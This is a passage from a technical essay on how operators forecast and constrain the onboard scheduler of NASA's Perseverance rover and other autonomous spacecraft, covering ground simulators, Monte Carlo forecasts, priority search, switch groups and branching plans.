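Bernard and colleagues also had trouble with the telemetry. Each message reported a change, so engineers needed the earlier messages to make sense of it. One ground display couldn't handle missing packets and showed some incorrect information about the plan's progress. Each PlanSummary from OBP contains a complete timetable, so a lost report should have less effect on how engineers interpret later ones. Remote Agent resembled Perseverance more closely in how it reported the state of its fault-diagnosis program. The spacecraft sent only a small part of that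 program's internal state, and a ground copy worked out the rest, much as test_gen does for OBP.

### Ground planners on later missions

Not every later mission had a planner both onboard and on the ground. Scientists working with Earth Observing One could also use CASPER, its onboard planner, on the ground to choose compatible observations. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity had a ground planner called MAPGEN for most of their mission but no onboard scheduler. Hazelrig and colleagues say that engineers proposed CASPER for those rovers in 2007 but didn't get approval. Curiosity's designers also considered an onboard scheduler but left it out.

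The Perseverance team used Copilot, the ground copy, from the day of landing in February 2021, more than two and a half years before OBP took over from master sequences. During that time, people turned every timetable into fixed commands before anything went to the rover, so the planners could learn how the algorithm behaved while its mistakes were easy to correct. When OBP took over, they mostly had to get used to the fact that the timetable could now change.

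This order probably helped the forecasts as well. According to Connell and colleagues, the ground software added ordering and timing constraints to the first plans under OBP. These constraints left the onboard timetables few ways to differ from the ones the team already understood, but they took more work to develop and let the rover use less of the time it saved.

### The cost of keeping copies

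A forecast goes wrong if the rover and the ground run different versions of the planner. Engineers have to carry each relevant change in the flight software over to Copilot, SSim and test_gen, and then check that the results still agree. Remote Agent's developers checked this by running the same planner tests on ordinary workstations and on computers like the spacecraft's. They ran about 269 planner tests on the workstations for each of six releases, more than 1,600 runs in total. They ran 54 on the flight-type computers, partly to check that the planner worked the same way on both.

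Hazelrig and colleagues say that development of OBP's flight software has ended, so Perseverance's team now has fewer flight software changes to keep up with. The ground tools continue to change, and an update to Copilot can alter the forecast without any change on the rover, for example by setting the priorities differently.

The simulator has to be ready much earlier than ground tools usually are. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that a mission with onboard autonomy can't develop its ground system on the traditional schedule and needs a high-fidelity simulator like SSim. JPL had SSim and Copilot in use at landing, but building for OBP from the start meant postponing improvements to existing practices, usually for years. Four months before landing, each attempt to package a command load for sending still took more than two hours. Copilot's own power model had not yet been validated, so the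 team used a separate one called MMPAT.

Once the team relied on SSim to check command loads, a fault in SSim could also stop the rover from using OBP. The team's conditions for returning to master sequences included any SSim problem that left a gap in command checking. A mission that adds a ground copy to make its planner predictable therefore depends on another program working every day.

Sharing the algorithm also has a drawback, because the copy repeats its errors. If OBP miscalculated the energy needed for two overlapping warm-ups, Copilot would make the same mistake, and its forecast would still match the rover's timetable. The error would become apparent only when the battery ran lower than both had predicted. Shared inputs cause the same problem. Copilot takes activity durations from the activity dictionary, and OBP gets them from the same dictionary through the plan file. If the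 dictionary lists 60 minutes for a measurement that takes 90, both the ground and the rover will reserve only 60.

Tests with real equipment can catch some of these errors. Reich and Chien describe four test systems, each with fewer simulated parts than the last. The simplest ran OBP's flight code and simulated everything else, including the rest of the flight software. The second ran all the flight software on workstations at up to eight times real speed, and engineers did most of the formal testing on it. The third added a real flight computer, and the fourth also had a real battery, heating hardware, mechanisms and instruments. An error in a battery model can go unnoticed in the first three because each checks the software against a simulated battery.

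An independent calculation could also reveal an error that Copilot and OBP share. Operators might detect an error in one of the mission's three power models when the models disagree. But until someone reconciles the models, operators can't easily tell a new error from a difference that was always there.

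## Simulating many possible days before uplink

SSim normally gives operators one forecast, based on the durations and temperatures they think most likely. They can also estimate how often each activity will run by running a ground copy many times with different inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. For each simulated sol, the computer draws a random duration for every activity from a distribution based on how much that duration tends to vary. It may also draw the battery's starting charge, the temperatures and possible faults. It builds a timetable, lets the activities end at their drawn times, and reschedules whenever the rover would. Finally, it counts the simulated sols on which each activity ran.

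The count adds information even in the small example from OBP's algorithm, where activity A ended early and B took the slot that C needed. A starts at 10:00 and should take an hour, and C runs only if A ends after 10:45 and no later than 11:00. Suppose A's duration is normally distributed with a mean of 54 minutes and a 10 percent chance of exceeding an hour, which makes the standard deviation about 4.7 minutes. A then ends too early for C on about 3 percent of sols and too late on 10 percent, so C runs on about 87 percent. A single forecast in which A takes exactly an hour would include C but not show the chance that it doesn't run.

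Simulating more sols makes the estimate more accurate. If an activity runs with probability p, the standard error of an estimate from N simulated sols is √(p(1 − p)/N). For C, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with ten sols and 1 point with a thousand.

### Searching for better priorities

Chi, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness*, used simulated failures to improve a plan before uplink. They developed the method at JPL while the Perseverance team was still building OBP. They treated the onboard scheduler as fixed. Of the settings that the ground sends with each activity, they changed only the priority and the preferred start time, which the scheduler uses if it can.

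Their method, Parameter Search, works as follows:

1. The ground software gives every activity a starting priority. Activities with fixed times, such as relay passes, always rank highest, and no activity ranks above one it depends on.
2. It simulates the sol ten times, drawing new durations and rescheduling as each simulated sol goes on.
3. It scores the settings by how many activities ran. The battery's charge at handover matters only as a secondary score.
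4. It "blames" every activity that failed to run in at least one of the ten simulations.
5. It changes the priorities or preferred times in response and returns to step 2.

The search stops when the simulations include every activity or when time runs out. Time matters because each trial simulates ten sols with about 15 reschedulings per sol, so it needs about 150 scheduler runs and could take minutes.

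The researchers tried several rules for step 5. The simplest raised each blamed activity by a constant amount, but it did poorly because the search kept returning to the same settings. They compared six others with a "portfolio", which picked one of the rules at random for each trial. The last column shows how many more activities each rule lost per sol than the portfolio did, on average:

| Rule | Response to a failed activity | Extra activities lost |
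|---|---|---|
| Max step | Move it to the top of the list | 0.087 |
| Stochastic step | Raise it by a random amount | 0.072 |
| Intersect | Rank it just above the activities that compete with it for equipment and time | 0.118 |
| Intermediate schedules | Raise it according to how often it failed to run or was missing from a timetable during the sol | 0.335 |
| Start window | Move other activities' preferred times to where no failed activity could start | 0.067 |
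| Past start | Move competing activities' preferred times away from times when it ran in earlier trials | 0.081 |

The test plans came from "sol types", the mission's best guesses at what Perseverance would do on different kinds of sol. Each plan had 20 to 40 activities. By default, activities took 90 percent of their predicted duration on average, and 10 percent of them ran late. To make the plans harder, the researchers narrowed the ranges of start times by 10 to 50 percent, lowered the starting charge from 100 to as little as 60 percent of its maximum, and varied the share of late activities from 0 to 40 percent.

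They compared the search with three fixed ways of setting priorities without simulation: at random, by latest permitted start (most urgent first), and by the order of activities in a timetable built by a human expert. Every version of the search lost significantly fewer activities than every fixed method (p < 0.01). Ranking by latest start did best among the fixed methods, ahead of the expert's order.

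No rule was best on every kind of plan. Changing priorities worked better when the ranges of start times were narrow, and changing preferred times worked better when many activities ran late, because late activities cause problems for the activities right after them. Leaving a gap between two neighbouring activities removes that risk, but swapping them doesn't.

Chi and colleagues point out that even 0.05 activities a sol matters, since it amounts to one lost activity every 20 sols. Curiosity had dropped about one every 90 sols, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers made many of their test plans unusually tight. The comparison with the expert is also limited, because the expert built a timetable and the researchers turned its order into priorities, rather than asking an expert on OBP to choose priorities. The researchers also tuned and tested the settings in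 the same kind of simulation, so the results show how well the search works when the assumed durations are right.

### Ranking C above B

Suppose C can't start before 10:30, so that B is the only activity competing with it for the same times. If C fails in any of the ten simulations, the Intersect rule moves it to just above B. The scheduler then considers C first, with these results:

| A ends | C runs | B runs |
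|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | 10:40–11:10 | 12:00–12:45 |
| 11:00 | 11:00–11:30 | 12:00–12:45 |

The repair works in both cases because B can wait until after the relay pass. With the assumed durations, C now runs on 90 percent of sols instead of 87.

C still fails whenever A runs past 11:00. About two-thirds of ten-simulation batches would include at least one such sol, and the search would flag C again even though raising its priority can't help. The operators would need another fix, such as cutting A off at 11:00 or letting C start later.

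They also wouldn't have needed a simulation to find the repair. C has the earlier deadline, so ranking by latest start puts it above B from the outset. A safe order is harder to see in a plan with 30 activities that compete for energy as well as time. But Chi and colleagues note that changing the order is unlikely to help when the plan needs more energy than the rover has.

### A prediction tool for a flight past Triton

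If Perseverance misses an observation, its team can often try again on a later sol. A probe flying past a moon may have only one chance, so its operators have more reason to examine unlikely outcomes before uplink. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) designed ground tools for an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. The probe would map Triton and rearrange its plan to observe any plume it detected rising from the surface.

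Operators would first specify probability distributions for how long activities take, how much power they use, how many plumes there are and whether a camera develops a fault. The prediction tool would draw values from these distributions and pass them to a simulator. The simulator modelled the probe's position, orientation, temperature, power, data storage and instruments, as well as plumes and Neptune's magnetic field. It also ran MEXEC, a JPL program that plans and carries out activities, with a stand-in for the plume detector. The researchers built the tool to spread thousands of runs over many cloud computers. Parts of the simulator were still unfinished.

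The researchers designed a screen for operators that lists possible outcomes from most to least likely. If a scientist adds an observation, arrows show which outcomes become more or less likely. Beside the list, a timeline overlays the activities, instrument modes, storage and battery charge from all the runs, with shading showing the range of values. Operators can open a single run, or a cluster of similar runs, to see what led to it. After the flyby, they can look for the cluster that most resembles the telemetry, which could help them work out what happened if some data never arrived.

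Six people tried the design over three days, two from the research team and four from JPL flight projects. They planned a flyby, sent the plan and analysed the results, using mock-ups that a facilitator clicked through. The researchers added a camera reset to the scenario, so the probe photographed only the less important of the planned features.

The participants first saw rough predictions, then detailed ones from 10,000 simulated scenarios. The detailed predictions gave the probe a 2 percent chance of observing every plume the scientists wanted. One scientist said that a team could have spent a month choosing between observations, only to learn that it had been "arguments and drama for nothing". An outcome with a 2 percent chance would appear about 200 times in 10,000 simulations, but ten simulations would have only an 18 percent chance of including it at all.

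The probabilities also caused disagreements. When a colleague added an observation, the chance of making one scientist's observation fell from near certainty to 70 percent, and the scientist felt that the change had compromised the observation. The group had to rank its observations instead of deciding which to cut, and accept that nobody knew exactly where the cutoff would fall.

The participants generally managed their tasks, which suggests that operators can plan with such forecasts, though a third of the participants already knew the scenario. The trial couldn't test whether the forecasts were accurate, because there was no real spacecraft to compare them with. In a later account of the project, *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) warn that small changes in a spacecraft's state can produce very different but equally normal sequences of activities.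 They were still putting the tools into working form at the time.

### Why Perseverance's team simulates one sol

According to Hazelrig and colleagues, Perseverance's team originally meant to simulate the "multiverse" of ways a plan could go and change the plan to prevent the bad ones before sending it. The team now simulates only the most likely sol, sends the plan, and reacts to any problems that occur.

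The team trusts a plan's constraints to determine most of the sol's schedule because constraints can rule out many possible orders of activities. For example, six activities can run in 720 different orders. If three of them use the camera mast, three use the arm, and all the mast work must come first, there are 36. If the operators also fix the order within each group, only one remains. On Perseverance, three instruments share the mast and its heating, and three more share the turret at the end of the arm. The mast can't be used while the arm is placing an instrument. Limits on a plan's complexity and the time windows of science observations narrow the possibilities further.

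The rule against plans that branch into quite different sols also saves the team work. If the rover might either drill a rock or drive to the next outcrop, the team would have to choose targets, write sequences and run checks for both, but it has time to prepare only one sol's work. The next morning's planners would also have to prepare for two starting points. The rule removes the outcomes that a large set of simulations would be most useful for finding, and leaves mostly differences in timing and in which optional activities run.

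Finally, the team relies on other protections if the forecast is wrong. SSim checks the command load before uplink, the sequences limit what each activity can do, and the flight software settles conflicts and responds to faults. A bad outcome is therefore more likely to mean a lost activity than danger to the rover. Simulating one sol makes sense for a vehicle that can stop and wait for instructions, but this argument wouldn't hold for the imaginary probe at Triton, which can't stop flying.

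It is less clear whether the team uses Monte Carlo simulation to tune priorities each day. The mission intended to in 2019, more than a year before landing. *Validation of Flight and Ground Autonomous Scheduling* (Chien, Agrawal and Chi, 2019), a JPL research poster, reported that Copilot included the search, that the mission had "baselined" Copilot for ground scheduling, and that the researchers had tested the method on nine sol types. But as of March 2021, Yelamanchili and colleagues described Copilot's daily job as scheduling the rover's sleep and heating.

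Later accounts give little sign of the search. The 2025 talk by Connell and colleagues describes Copilot's processing before and after scheduling but doesn't mention random durations. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025), a talk by an engineer on the project, lists preferred start times among the OBP features that the mission has not turned on and does not plan to. Two of the six rules in the comparison therefore have nothing to adjust on Perseverance. Copilot may still adjust priorities after a failed trial, but these accounts don't show that it tests them against many random sols. The daily forecast appears to be a single simulation.

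### Brittle activities and helper activities

Without a forecast of many sols, the planners need another way to find brittle activities. For those that need heating, COCPIT checks how flexible the timing is. Chien explains that if such an activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, COCPIT adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so that the rover begins heating sooner. For example, an observation that must start by 11:00, and that OBP would otherwise schedule for 10:50, has only 10 minutes of flexibility and would get a helper.

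Suppose the error in the predicted warm-up time has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Without a helper, the warm-up would run more than 10 minutes over the prediction on 16 percent of sols, and the rover would lose the observation. With the helper, the rover would lose the observation only if the warm-up ran more than 30 minutes over, which would happen about once in 700 sols.

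The rover uses the extra energy on every sol, including the 84 percent when it didn't need to. By the Curiosity study's rule of thumb, 20 more minutes awake use about 33 watt-hours. The heater also has to keep the part warm for 20 minutes longer, and the warm-up may take more energy because it starts at a colder time of day. Operators might accept the extra energy use for a measurement they can't repeat, but not for a routine picture of the sky.

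The fixed threshold can't make that distinction, and it treats similar activities very differently. With the same warm-up errors, an activity with 14 minutes of flexibility gets a helper and almost never fails, while one with 16 minutes gets none and fails on about 5 percent of sols. Chien suggests that a risk model for durations could warn operators about brittle activities. He describes it as something a team could build, which is further reason to doubt that Perseverance's planners used one daily in 2025.

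Hazelrig and colleagues argue for the simple rule on practical grounds. Protecting brittle activities by hand was tedious for the planners, and teaching the whole operations team how OBP handled heating would have been much harder than automating the fix. The automatic rule suits some instruments less well than others. Waldram says that SHERLOC, the spectrometer on the arm, tolerates flexible heating poorly because its lowest and highest permitted temperatures are so close together.

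An activity can be brittle because the one before it may run long. Earlier heating doesn't help in that case, so the operators stop the preceding activity at a cutoff time that leaves room for cleanup. If a drive must start by 13:00 and cleaning up after the preceding images takes 5 minutes, they can stop the images at 12:55.

### What sampling misses

The accuracy of a Monte Carlo forecast depends on the distributions the operators choose. Chi and colleagues assumed that activities would take 90 percent of their predicted duration on average, because the mission wanted to plan with less margin, although Curiosity's had finished about 30 percent early. In the A, B, C example, if A takes 42 minutes on average instead of 54, still with a 10 percent chance of running over an hour, C runs on only 32 percent of sols under the original ranking, instead of the forecast 87 percent. Ranking C above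 B would let C run on 90 percent of sols in both cases, so a good repair can work even when the forecast that prompted it is wrong.

Chi and colleagues also drew each activity's duration independently. Suppose three activities each have a 10 percent chance of running late. If the causes are unrelated, all three run late on one sol in a thousand. If a cold morning delays all of them, they could all run late on one sol in ten. A simulation that leaves out the shared cause will seriously underestimate how often a plan runs out of time.

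Operators need many runs to see rare events. If an outcome has a 1 percent chance of occurring in each simulated sol, ten sols give them only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and they would need about 300 for a 95 percent chance. Chi and colleagues propose importance sampling, which draws unusual cases more often and corrects for this when counting. For example, if the computer makes a very late finish five times as common as it should be, each run that includes one counts as a fifth of a run. Operators learn more about late finishes from the same number of runs, but they still have to know which cases to look for.

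Running more simulations can't reveal an event that the distributions exclude. Chi and colleagues varied only durations, drawing them from a normal distribution. Under their default settings, a drive that stopped after a tenth of its predicted time would be more than ten standard deviations from the mean, so the simulation would in effect never include one. But wheel slip stopped Perseverance a tenth of the way through its drive on sol 548. The tool for the Triton mission could include faults, but only those that someone had thought of and given a probability.

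Running a simulation ten thousand times makes its estimate more precise but does not correct errors in the simulator, which affect every run. Waldram counted six anomaly reports about activity failures under the new system by March 2025. He attributed 3.5 of them to flaws in the heating data that the ground prepares for OBP, 1.5 to OBP's software and one to a ground tool process, using halves where causes were shared. If a simulation used the same faulty heating data, it would repeat the error on every simulated sol.

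The mission's conservative power model would cause a similar problem for optional activities. If the model predicted too little energy in every simulation, an optional observation might run on 70 percent of simulated sols. In flight, 96 percent of optional activities ran, by Chien's informal count. Operators could detect such a bias by grouping forecasts by probability and comparing them with what happened. Activities forecast at 70 percent should run about 70 percent of the time. This check requires the team to record a probability for each activity before uplink, which it can't get by simulating only the most likely sol.

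## Limiting the spacecraft to choices approved on the ground

Perseverance's team can plan from one simulated sol largely because the team has limited what the onboard planner may do. The rover chooses from a fixed set of activities that people on Earth have written and checked. Operators therefore know every activity that could run, even when they can't predict which ones the rover will choose.

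A menu also makes the outcomes countable. Each independent choice of whether to run an activity doubles the number of outcomes, so n choices give up to 2ⁿ. Five choices give 32 outcomes, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. These figures cover which activities run, but not when.

Rules that link the choices reduce the number of possible outcomes. If each of five optional activities requires the one before it, the outcomes differ only in how many activities the rover completes, so there are 6 instead of 32.

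Operators can check the commands for each activity separately and let the onboard software decide whether a combination fits. Ten optional activities then need ten sets of checks instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. This works as long as the activities affect one another only through things the software tracks, such as time, energy and shared equipment. If one activity changes a camera setting that another relies on, separate checks would miss the problem.

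OBP's developers had the same difficulty when they tested it. Chien says they had to reduce the many ways a sol could go to a finite number of tests. They mostly tested one capability at a time, and added a smaller set of full scenarios converted from plans the rover had already run under master sequences.

### Time windows and ordering rules

The most restrictive sets of approved choices fix the activities and leave only their timing open. In COCPIT, planners give an activity a time window, either in Mars time or relative to an event. Connell and colleagues call the shortest possible window a "pin", because it holds the activity to one start time. Dependencies and cutoff times restrict the timing further.

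A wide window makes an activity more likely to run but its start time less certain. Suppose a photograph needs the light at 16:00 or soon after, and the activity before it should end at 15:55, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the planners fix the photograph's start at 16:00, the rover misses it on the 16 percent of sols when the earlier activity runs past that time. If they let it start at any time until 16:30, the rover almost always takes it, usually at 16:00 and sometimes a few minutes later.

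If Copilot can't fit in a required activity, the planners can see why and change the activity's window before uplink. They can't predict exactly when each activity will start, or the order of any two activities they have left free to swap. Some sequences inside the activities had relied on exact start times, so the teams had to rewrite them.

Operators sometimes limit the planner's choices to protect the hardware. Perseverance has a small arm for handling samples, and Waldram explains that switching the arm's heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, which could trip the fault protection or damage the hardware. Operators therefore make the rover stay awake through several activities in a row, although OBP would otherwise let it sleep between them.

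### Optional activities

OBP adds an optional activity if time, energy and other constraints allow. Waldram says atmospheric observations have suited this arrangement well because they usually run at about the same time each sol and nearly always fit. In one case the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned. This turned out to be a better time to see them, but a forecast of the film's lighting based on the plan would have been wrong.

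The ground's power forecast leaves optional activities out. Suppose it predicts a charge of 62 percent at handover, the minimum is 55, and the plan has three optional activities that use 3 percent each. Assume that OBP adds one only if the charge at handover will stay above the minimum:

| What happens on Mars | Optional activities that run | Charge at handover |
|---|---|---|
| Required activities use the predicted energy | 2 | 56% |
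| Required activities use 8 points less | 3 | 61% |
| Required activities use 8 points less, but there is no time for the others | 0 | 70% |

In the second case the forecast is nearly right, but only because two errors cancel. The operators can rely on the minimum but not on the predicted charge, and they can't tell from the forecast which optional activities to expect.

In Chien's informal count, 96 percent of optional activities ran, adding about 7.7 percent to the directly planned work. That amounts to one or two optional activities a sol, with one failing to run about every 18 sols. A sol with two optional activities has four possible outcomes, but if each activity runs 96 percent of the time, independently of the other, both run on about 92 percent of such sols.

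That success rate also suggests that the menus were too short to use all the spare energy. Waldram lists adding more optional activities as one way to use the energy that OBP saves. A longer menu would make the forecast harder, because the rover would regularly skip some items. Priorities would help. If ten optional activities used the same amount of energy and competed for nothing else, the rover would drop the lowest-priority ones first, giving 11 possible outcomes instead of 1,024.

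### Switch groups

A switch group is a set of versions of one activity, of which the scheduler must run exactly one. *Enabling Limited Resource-Bounded Disjunction in Scheduling* (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a mosaic that the rover could take in three sizes, lasting 100, 200 or 400 seconds. Scientists would prefer the largest, unless it meant losing another required activity. A group of three versions multiplies the number of possible outcomes by three, whereas three separate optional activities would multiply it by eight.

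OBP can't easily make this choice because it never moves an activity after placing it. It might place the largest mosaic and then have no room for a required activity later in the list. Agrawal and colleagues tested two kinds of solution while the mission was deciding what to include in OBP.

The first uses guards, which are limits that the ground calculates before the sol. The ground software schedules the smallest version using predicted durations. Any larger version must finish by the smallest one's scheduled end, so that it takes no time from later activities. If the smallest mosaic is scheduled from 12:00:00 to 12:01:40, the 200-second version has to start by 11:58:20 and the 400-second version by 11:55:00.

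A second guard protects the battery. In the more successful of two designs, the ground calculates the energy needed for the remaining required activities and adds the minimum charge for handover. The scheduler may choose a larger version only if at least that much charge would remain afterwards. If the later activities need 12 percent of the battery and the minimum is 50 percent, at least 62 percent must remain after the mosaic.

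Guards are useful for forecasting because operators know the limits before the sol. Suppose the activity before the mosaic is scheduled from 11:00 to 12:00. If its actual duration averages 54 minutes, with a 10 percent chance of exceeding an hour, it ends by 11:55:00 on about 58 percent of sols and by 11:58:20 on about 82 percent. With enough energy, the rover would take the largest mosaic on about 58 percent of sols, the middle one on 24 percent and the smallest on 18 percent.

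The other solution needs no limits from the ground. Shortly before the mosaic, the rover runs the scheduler with the largest version. If the timetable leaves out a required activity, the rover tries the next smaller version. This approach uses more of the slow processor's time, and the operators have to simulate the scheduler to predict its choice.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the methods by simulating 80 plans 20 times each. They made the plans by adding a switch group to variants of eight expected kinds of sol. A scheduler that always chose the largest version lost a required activity about once every 4 sols, and one that always chose the middle version lost one about every 14 sols. Both kinds of guard lost none with the strict time limit, and neither did repeated scheduling if the rover kept the smallest version whenever it was already about to start. The best methods performed nearly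 as well as a scheduler that knew every duration in advance.

When the researchers loosened the time guard, the rover lost required activities again. It sometimes lost more when it started the sol with more charge, though an operator would probably expect a fuller battery to make the plan safer. The extra energy let the rover choose a larger version of one activity, which used time that another activity needed. The test conditions also favored the scheduler, because no activity ran longer than predicted, each plan had only one group, and the guards did not account for data volume.

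### Prepared fragments

A spacecraft can also repair its plan using only pieces that people have prepared. Fox, Long and colleagues studied this approach for the European Space Agency in *On-board Timeline Validation and Repair*, using the software of Beagle 2, a small lander that failed on arrival at Mars in December 2003. They kept all plan construction on the ground, partly because flight computers were too limited and partly because scientists and operators weren't willing to give up control.

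Operators first divide the plan into fragments. Each fragment is a group of actions with one purpose, such as preparing an instrument, taking a measurement and stowing the instrument. If the instrument is broken, the whole fragment is dropped, because preparing or stowing the instrument would be pointless. Operators can also send spare fragments, called opportunities, for the lander to run if it has time and energy left.

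They then write rules between fragments. One kind requires that two fragments either both run, in a given order, or both be left out. Another sets their order if both run. A third prevents two fragments from running in the same plan. For example, it can ensure that the lander tests an instrument only when the instrument's normal measurements have failed.

Suppose a plan has four fragments: photographing a rock, grinding its surface, measuring the ground surface and recording the weather. Without rules, there are 16 possible combinations. If the first three must all run or all be left out, there are 4, but a lander that predicts the grinder will fail must then drop the photographs too, although the camera works. If the operators instead allow grinding only after the photographs, and measuring only after the grinding, there are 8 combinations, and the lander can keep the photographs.

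The onboard program checks a new plan against the lander's actual condition before starting it and again as it runs. When it predicts a failure, it waits as long as it reasonably can before changing anything, because earlier activities may use less energy than expected. It then removes the affected fragments and applies the rules to the rest.

Operators on the ground can check every fragment and rule in advance, but they can't tell when the lander will make a repair or which opportunities will fit. Fox and colleagues ran their prototype with simulated hardware, which showed that the approach was feasible but not how well operators could forecast what a real lander would do.

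### Plans with branches

In a contingent plan, the ground team writes complete alternative timetables and the conditions for switching to each one, but it can't write a timetable for every case. If each of 30 activities could end on time or late, the first delay could come at any of 30 points, and there would be about a billion possible combinations of outcomes.

Drummond, Bresina and Swanson (1994), in *Just-In-Case Scheduling*, dealt with this by preparing only for the most likely breaks in a schedule. They worked at NASA's Ames Research Center on an automatic telescope in Arizona. Each observation had to start within a set window, and the time needed to centre a star varied. If an observation ended after the next one's window had closed, the schedule broke and the telescope lost observing time while its computer made a new schedule.

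Their algorithm works during the day:

1. It uses records from earlier nights to estimate the earliest and latest times at which each observation could end.
2. It finds the observation at which the schedule is most likely to break.
3. It splits that point into two cases, one in which the next observation can start and one in which it can't.
4. It calls the ordinary scheduler to make a new timetable for the second case, and adds this to the plan as a branch.
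5. It repeats the process until time runs out.

For example, if the first observation starts at time 9 and takes 10 units, with a standard deviation of 2, the algorithm assumes that it ends between 17 and 21. If the next observation's window closes at 20, the algorithm estimates a 25 percent chance of a break and prepares a branch to use if the first observation ends after 20.

The first schedule for a real set of 116 observations had a 40 percent chance of lasting until morning and a 40 percent chance of breaking 14 percent of the way through the night. Adding one branch removed that early break, but a new break appeared a quarter of the way through. In 1,000 simulated nights, the schedule with ten branches lasted through 96 percent of the night on average.

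Each branch adds one timetable, so a plan with ten branches has 11 timetables, not 1,024. The count stays low because the algorithm distinguishes between outcomes only where they affect what can run next. The researchers estimated that about fifty branches would fit into the hour before twilight.

Drummond and colleagues thought the method would work well only if a few breaks accounted for most of the risk and the alternative schedules weren't more fragile than the original. The durations in their telescope schedules varied unusually little, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percent of the mean. In the simulations used to design Perseverance's scheduler, it was nearly 9 percent, so a rover would probably need more branches for the same protection. The branches covered only early and late finishes, so the telescope still had to reschedule if clouds hid the stars.

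Other Ames researchers applied branching to Mars rovers, whose energy, data storage and position are also uncertain. In *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*, Bresina, Dearden and colleagues criticized existing methods for relying on very simple models of actions and handling only very small problems. Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues (2003) proposed a way to build branching plans for rovers in *Incremental Contingency Planning*. According to a student review by Yates (2003), their method starts with a plan for the case where everything goes as expected, then adds branches where they would be most valuable, taking into account how likely the rover is to use them.

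That can lead to different branches from the ones the telescope's algorithm would choose. Suppose one break has a 20 percent chance of happening and would mean losing a sky picture worth 1 point, while another has a 5 percent chance and would mean losing a rock sample worth 10. The telescope's algorithm would prepare for the first because it is more likely. If a branch could prevent the whole loss, preparing for the second would save 0.5 points on average, and preparing for the first only 0.2.

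Branches let operators read every planned alternative in full, but branches take a lot of work to write. This is one reason Perseverance's team avoids plans that branch into quite different sols.

### Plans and policies for the Moon

The ground planning software for VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole, writes the branches itself. *SHERPA* (Balaban, Booth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software finds a route for the whole mission, identifies the points where the mission is most at risk, and adds contingency plans for them. The software then tests the plan in simulations with varying speeds, activity durations and power use, and with events such as lost communication. Planners can change the conditions for leaving the main route.

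The forecast matters because VIPER runs on solar power. Its battery lasts about ten hours in shadow, and the rover has to reach a safe parking place before Earth drops below the horizon for about two weeks each month. But people drive VIPER from Earth, so they mainly use the branches to decide what to do when a drive falls behind schedule. The team expects to recompute the plan several times during the mission, especially while the rover is parked.

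A spacecraft beyond the reach of live control could carry a policy instead, a rule that gives an action for every state it might be in. Balaban and colleagues are developing a version of SHERPA that computes such policies on the ground and reduces them to what are essentially lookup tables. Engineers could test a table thoroughly before flight, and the spacecraft could use it almost instantly with little power. The first policy is for the life-detection instruments of Enceladus Orbilander, a proposed mission to a moon of Saturn. In test scenarios it was more accurate than the mission's baseline procedure and used samples more efficiently.

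Operators could use the table to look up what the spacecraft would do in any state, but they would still need to predict which states it would reach. If it made six measurements, each with three possible results, it could follow up to 729 histories. The table can also be too large for people to read. If the state were described by ten quantities with five levels each, the table would need nearly 10 million entries. The developers intend the method for problems of limited size.

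A policy can also run out of good actions. In one simulated trial in *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023), three early faults put a solar-powered rover too far behind schedule under every policy except the one for the fastest driving speed. With that policy, the rover reached safety despite three more faults.

### Perseverance's staged release

Perseverance's team relies mainly on time windows, ordering rules and optional activities, and introduced even these gradually. Between May and July 2023, the team ran three tests on the rover. In the first, OBP controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. The second added relay passes, sleep and heating, and in the third OBP ran a full sol of real work. On 25 August, the team's planners began writing their daily plans with constraints, about six weeks before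 OBP took over.

In the first release, the ground software added extra constraints to each plan that kept the activities in order but let their times shift. Unless something failed, operators could therefore predict which activities would happen and in what order, but not exactly when.

Waldram says the first release met many of the team's energy-saving goals, but its restrictions kept the rover and its operators from making full use of the new system. After deployment, lifting those restrictions became the team's highest priority apart from urgent fixes. The second release let OBP reorder activities within the operators' constraints, add optional activities and give drives more time.

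Longer drives show how the extra freedom affects a forecast. The planners can't let the predicted charge fall below 40 percent, which limits how long a self-steered drive they can plan. On Mars the battery usually has more charge than predicted, and the activities before the drive often finish early. The drive can then start sooner and continue until a fixed time of day, unless its commands stop it because the charge is too low. The planners know the latest time the drive will end, but not how far the rover will go.

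OBP has several other capabilities that the mission has never switched on and doesn't intend to:

- switch groups
- expanding activities, which run until time or resources run out
- preferred start times
- complicated combinations of dependencies
- pausing for relay passes
- optimizing the plan around data volume limits

Waldram says the reasons varied, but in each case the benefit to operations didn't justify the work of testing the feature, developing procedures for it and rehearsing them. He gives no figures, so this is the judgement of the team that would have done that work. In 2022, Gaines and colleagues expected later releases to include expanding activities, switch groups and optional activities. Only optional activities went into use in that form. Drives got longer without expanding activities because they could start earlier and their own commands could stop them.

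Connell and colleagues add that more capabilities don't always make software better, because operators have to keep track of them. The flight software can handle more complicated dependencies than the planning tools offer. Leaving these out of the tools makes it easier for a human planner with a few hours to work out what a plan allows.

### Opportunities nobody foresaw

The main objection to menus is that people can't approve an activity for something they haven't thought of. If Perseverance ends a drive beside an unusual rock, the plan has no commands for examining it. The Curiosity productivity study suggested that waiting for people to see new surroundings was perhaps the largest cause of lost time, and extra sky pictures or panoramas would recover only part of that time.

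How much the mission loses depends on whether the opportunity lasts. The rock will still be there the next sol, so the mission usually loses only time, unless the rover has already driven on. A dust devil may be gone in minutes. Operators can schedule films for the hours when dust devils are common, but none may appear then, or the camera may be pointing the other way. A probe flying past a moon can't return to photograph a plume that its approved choices didn't cover.

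Menus of approved choices can also fail when something breaks in an unexpected way. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* describes a test case in which a rover maintains a base near the Moon's south pole.

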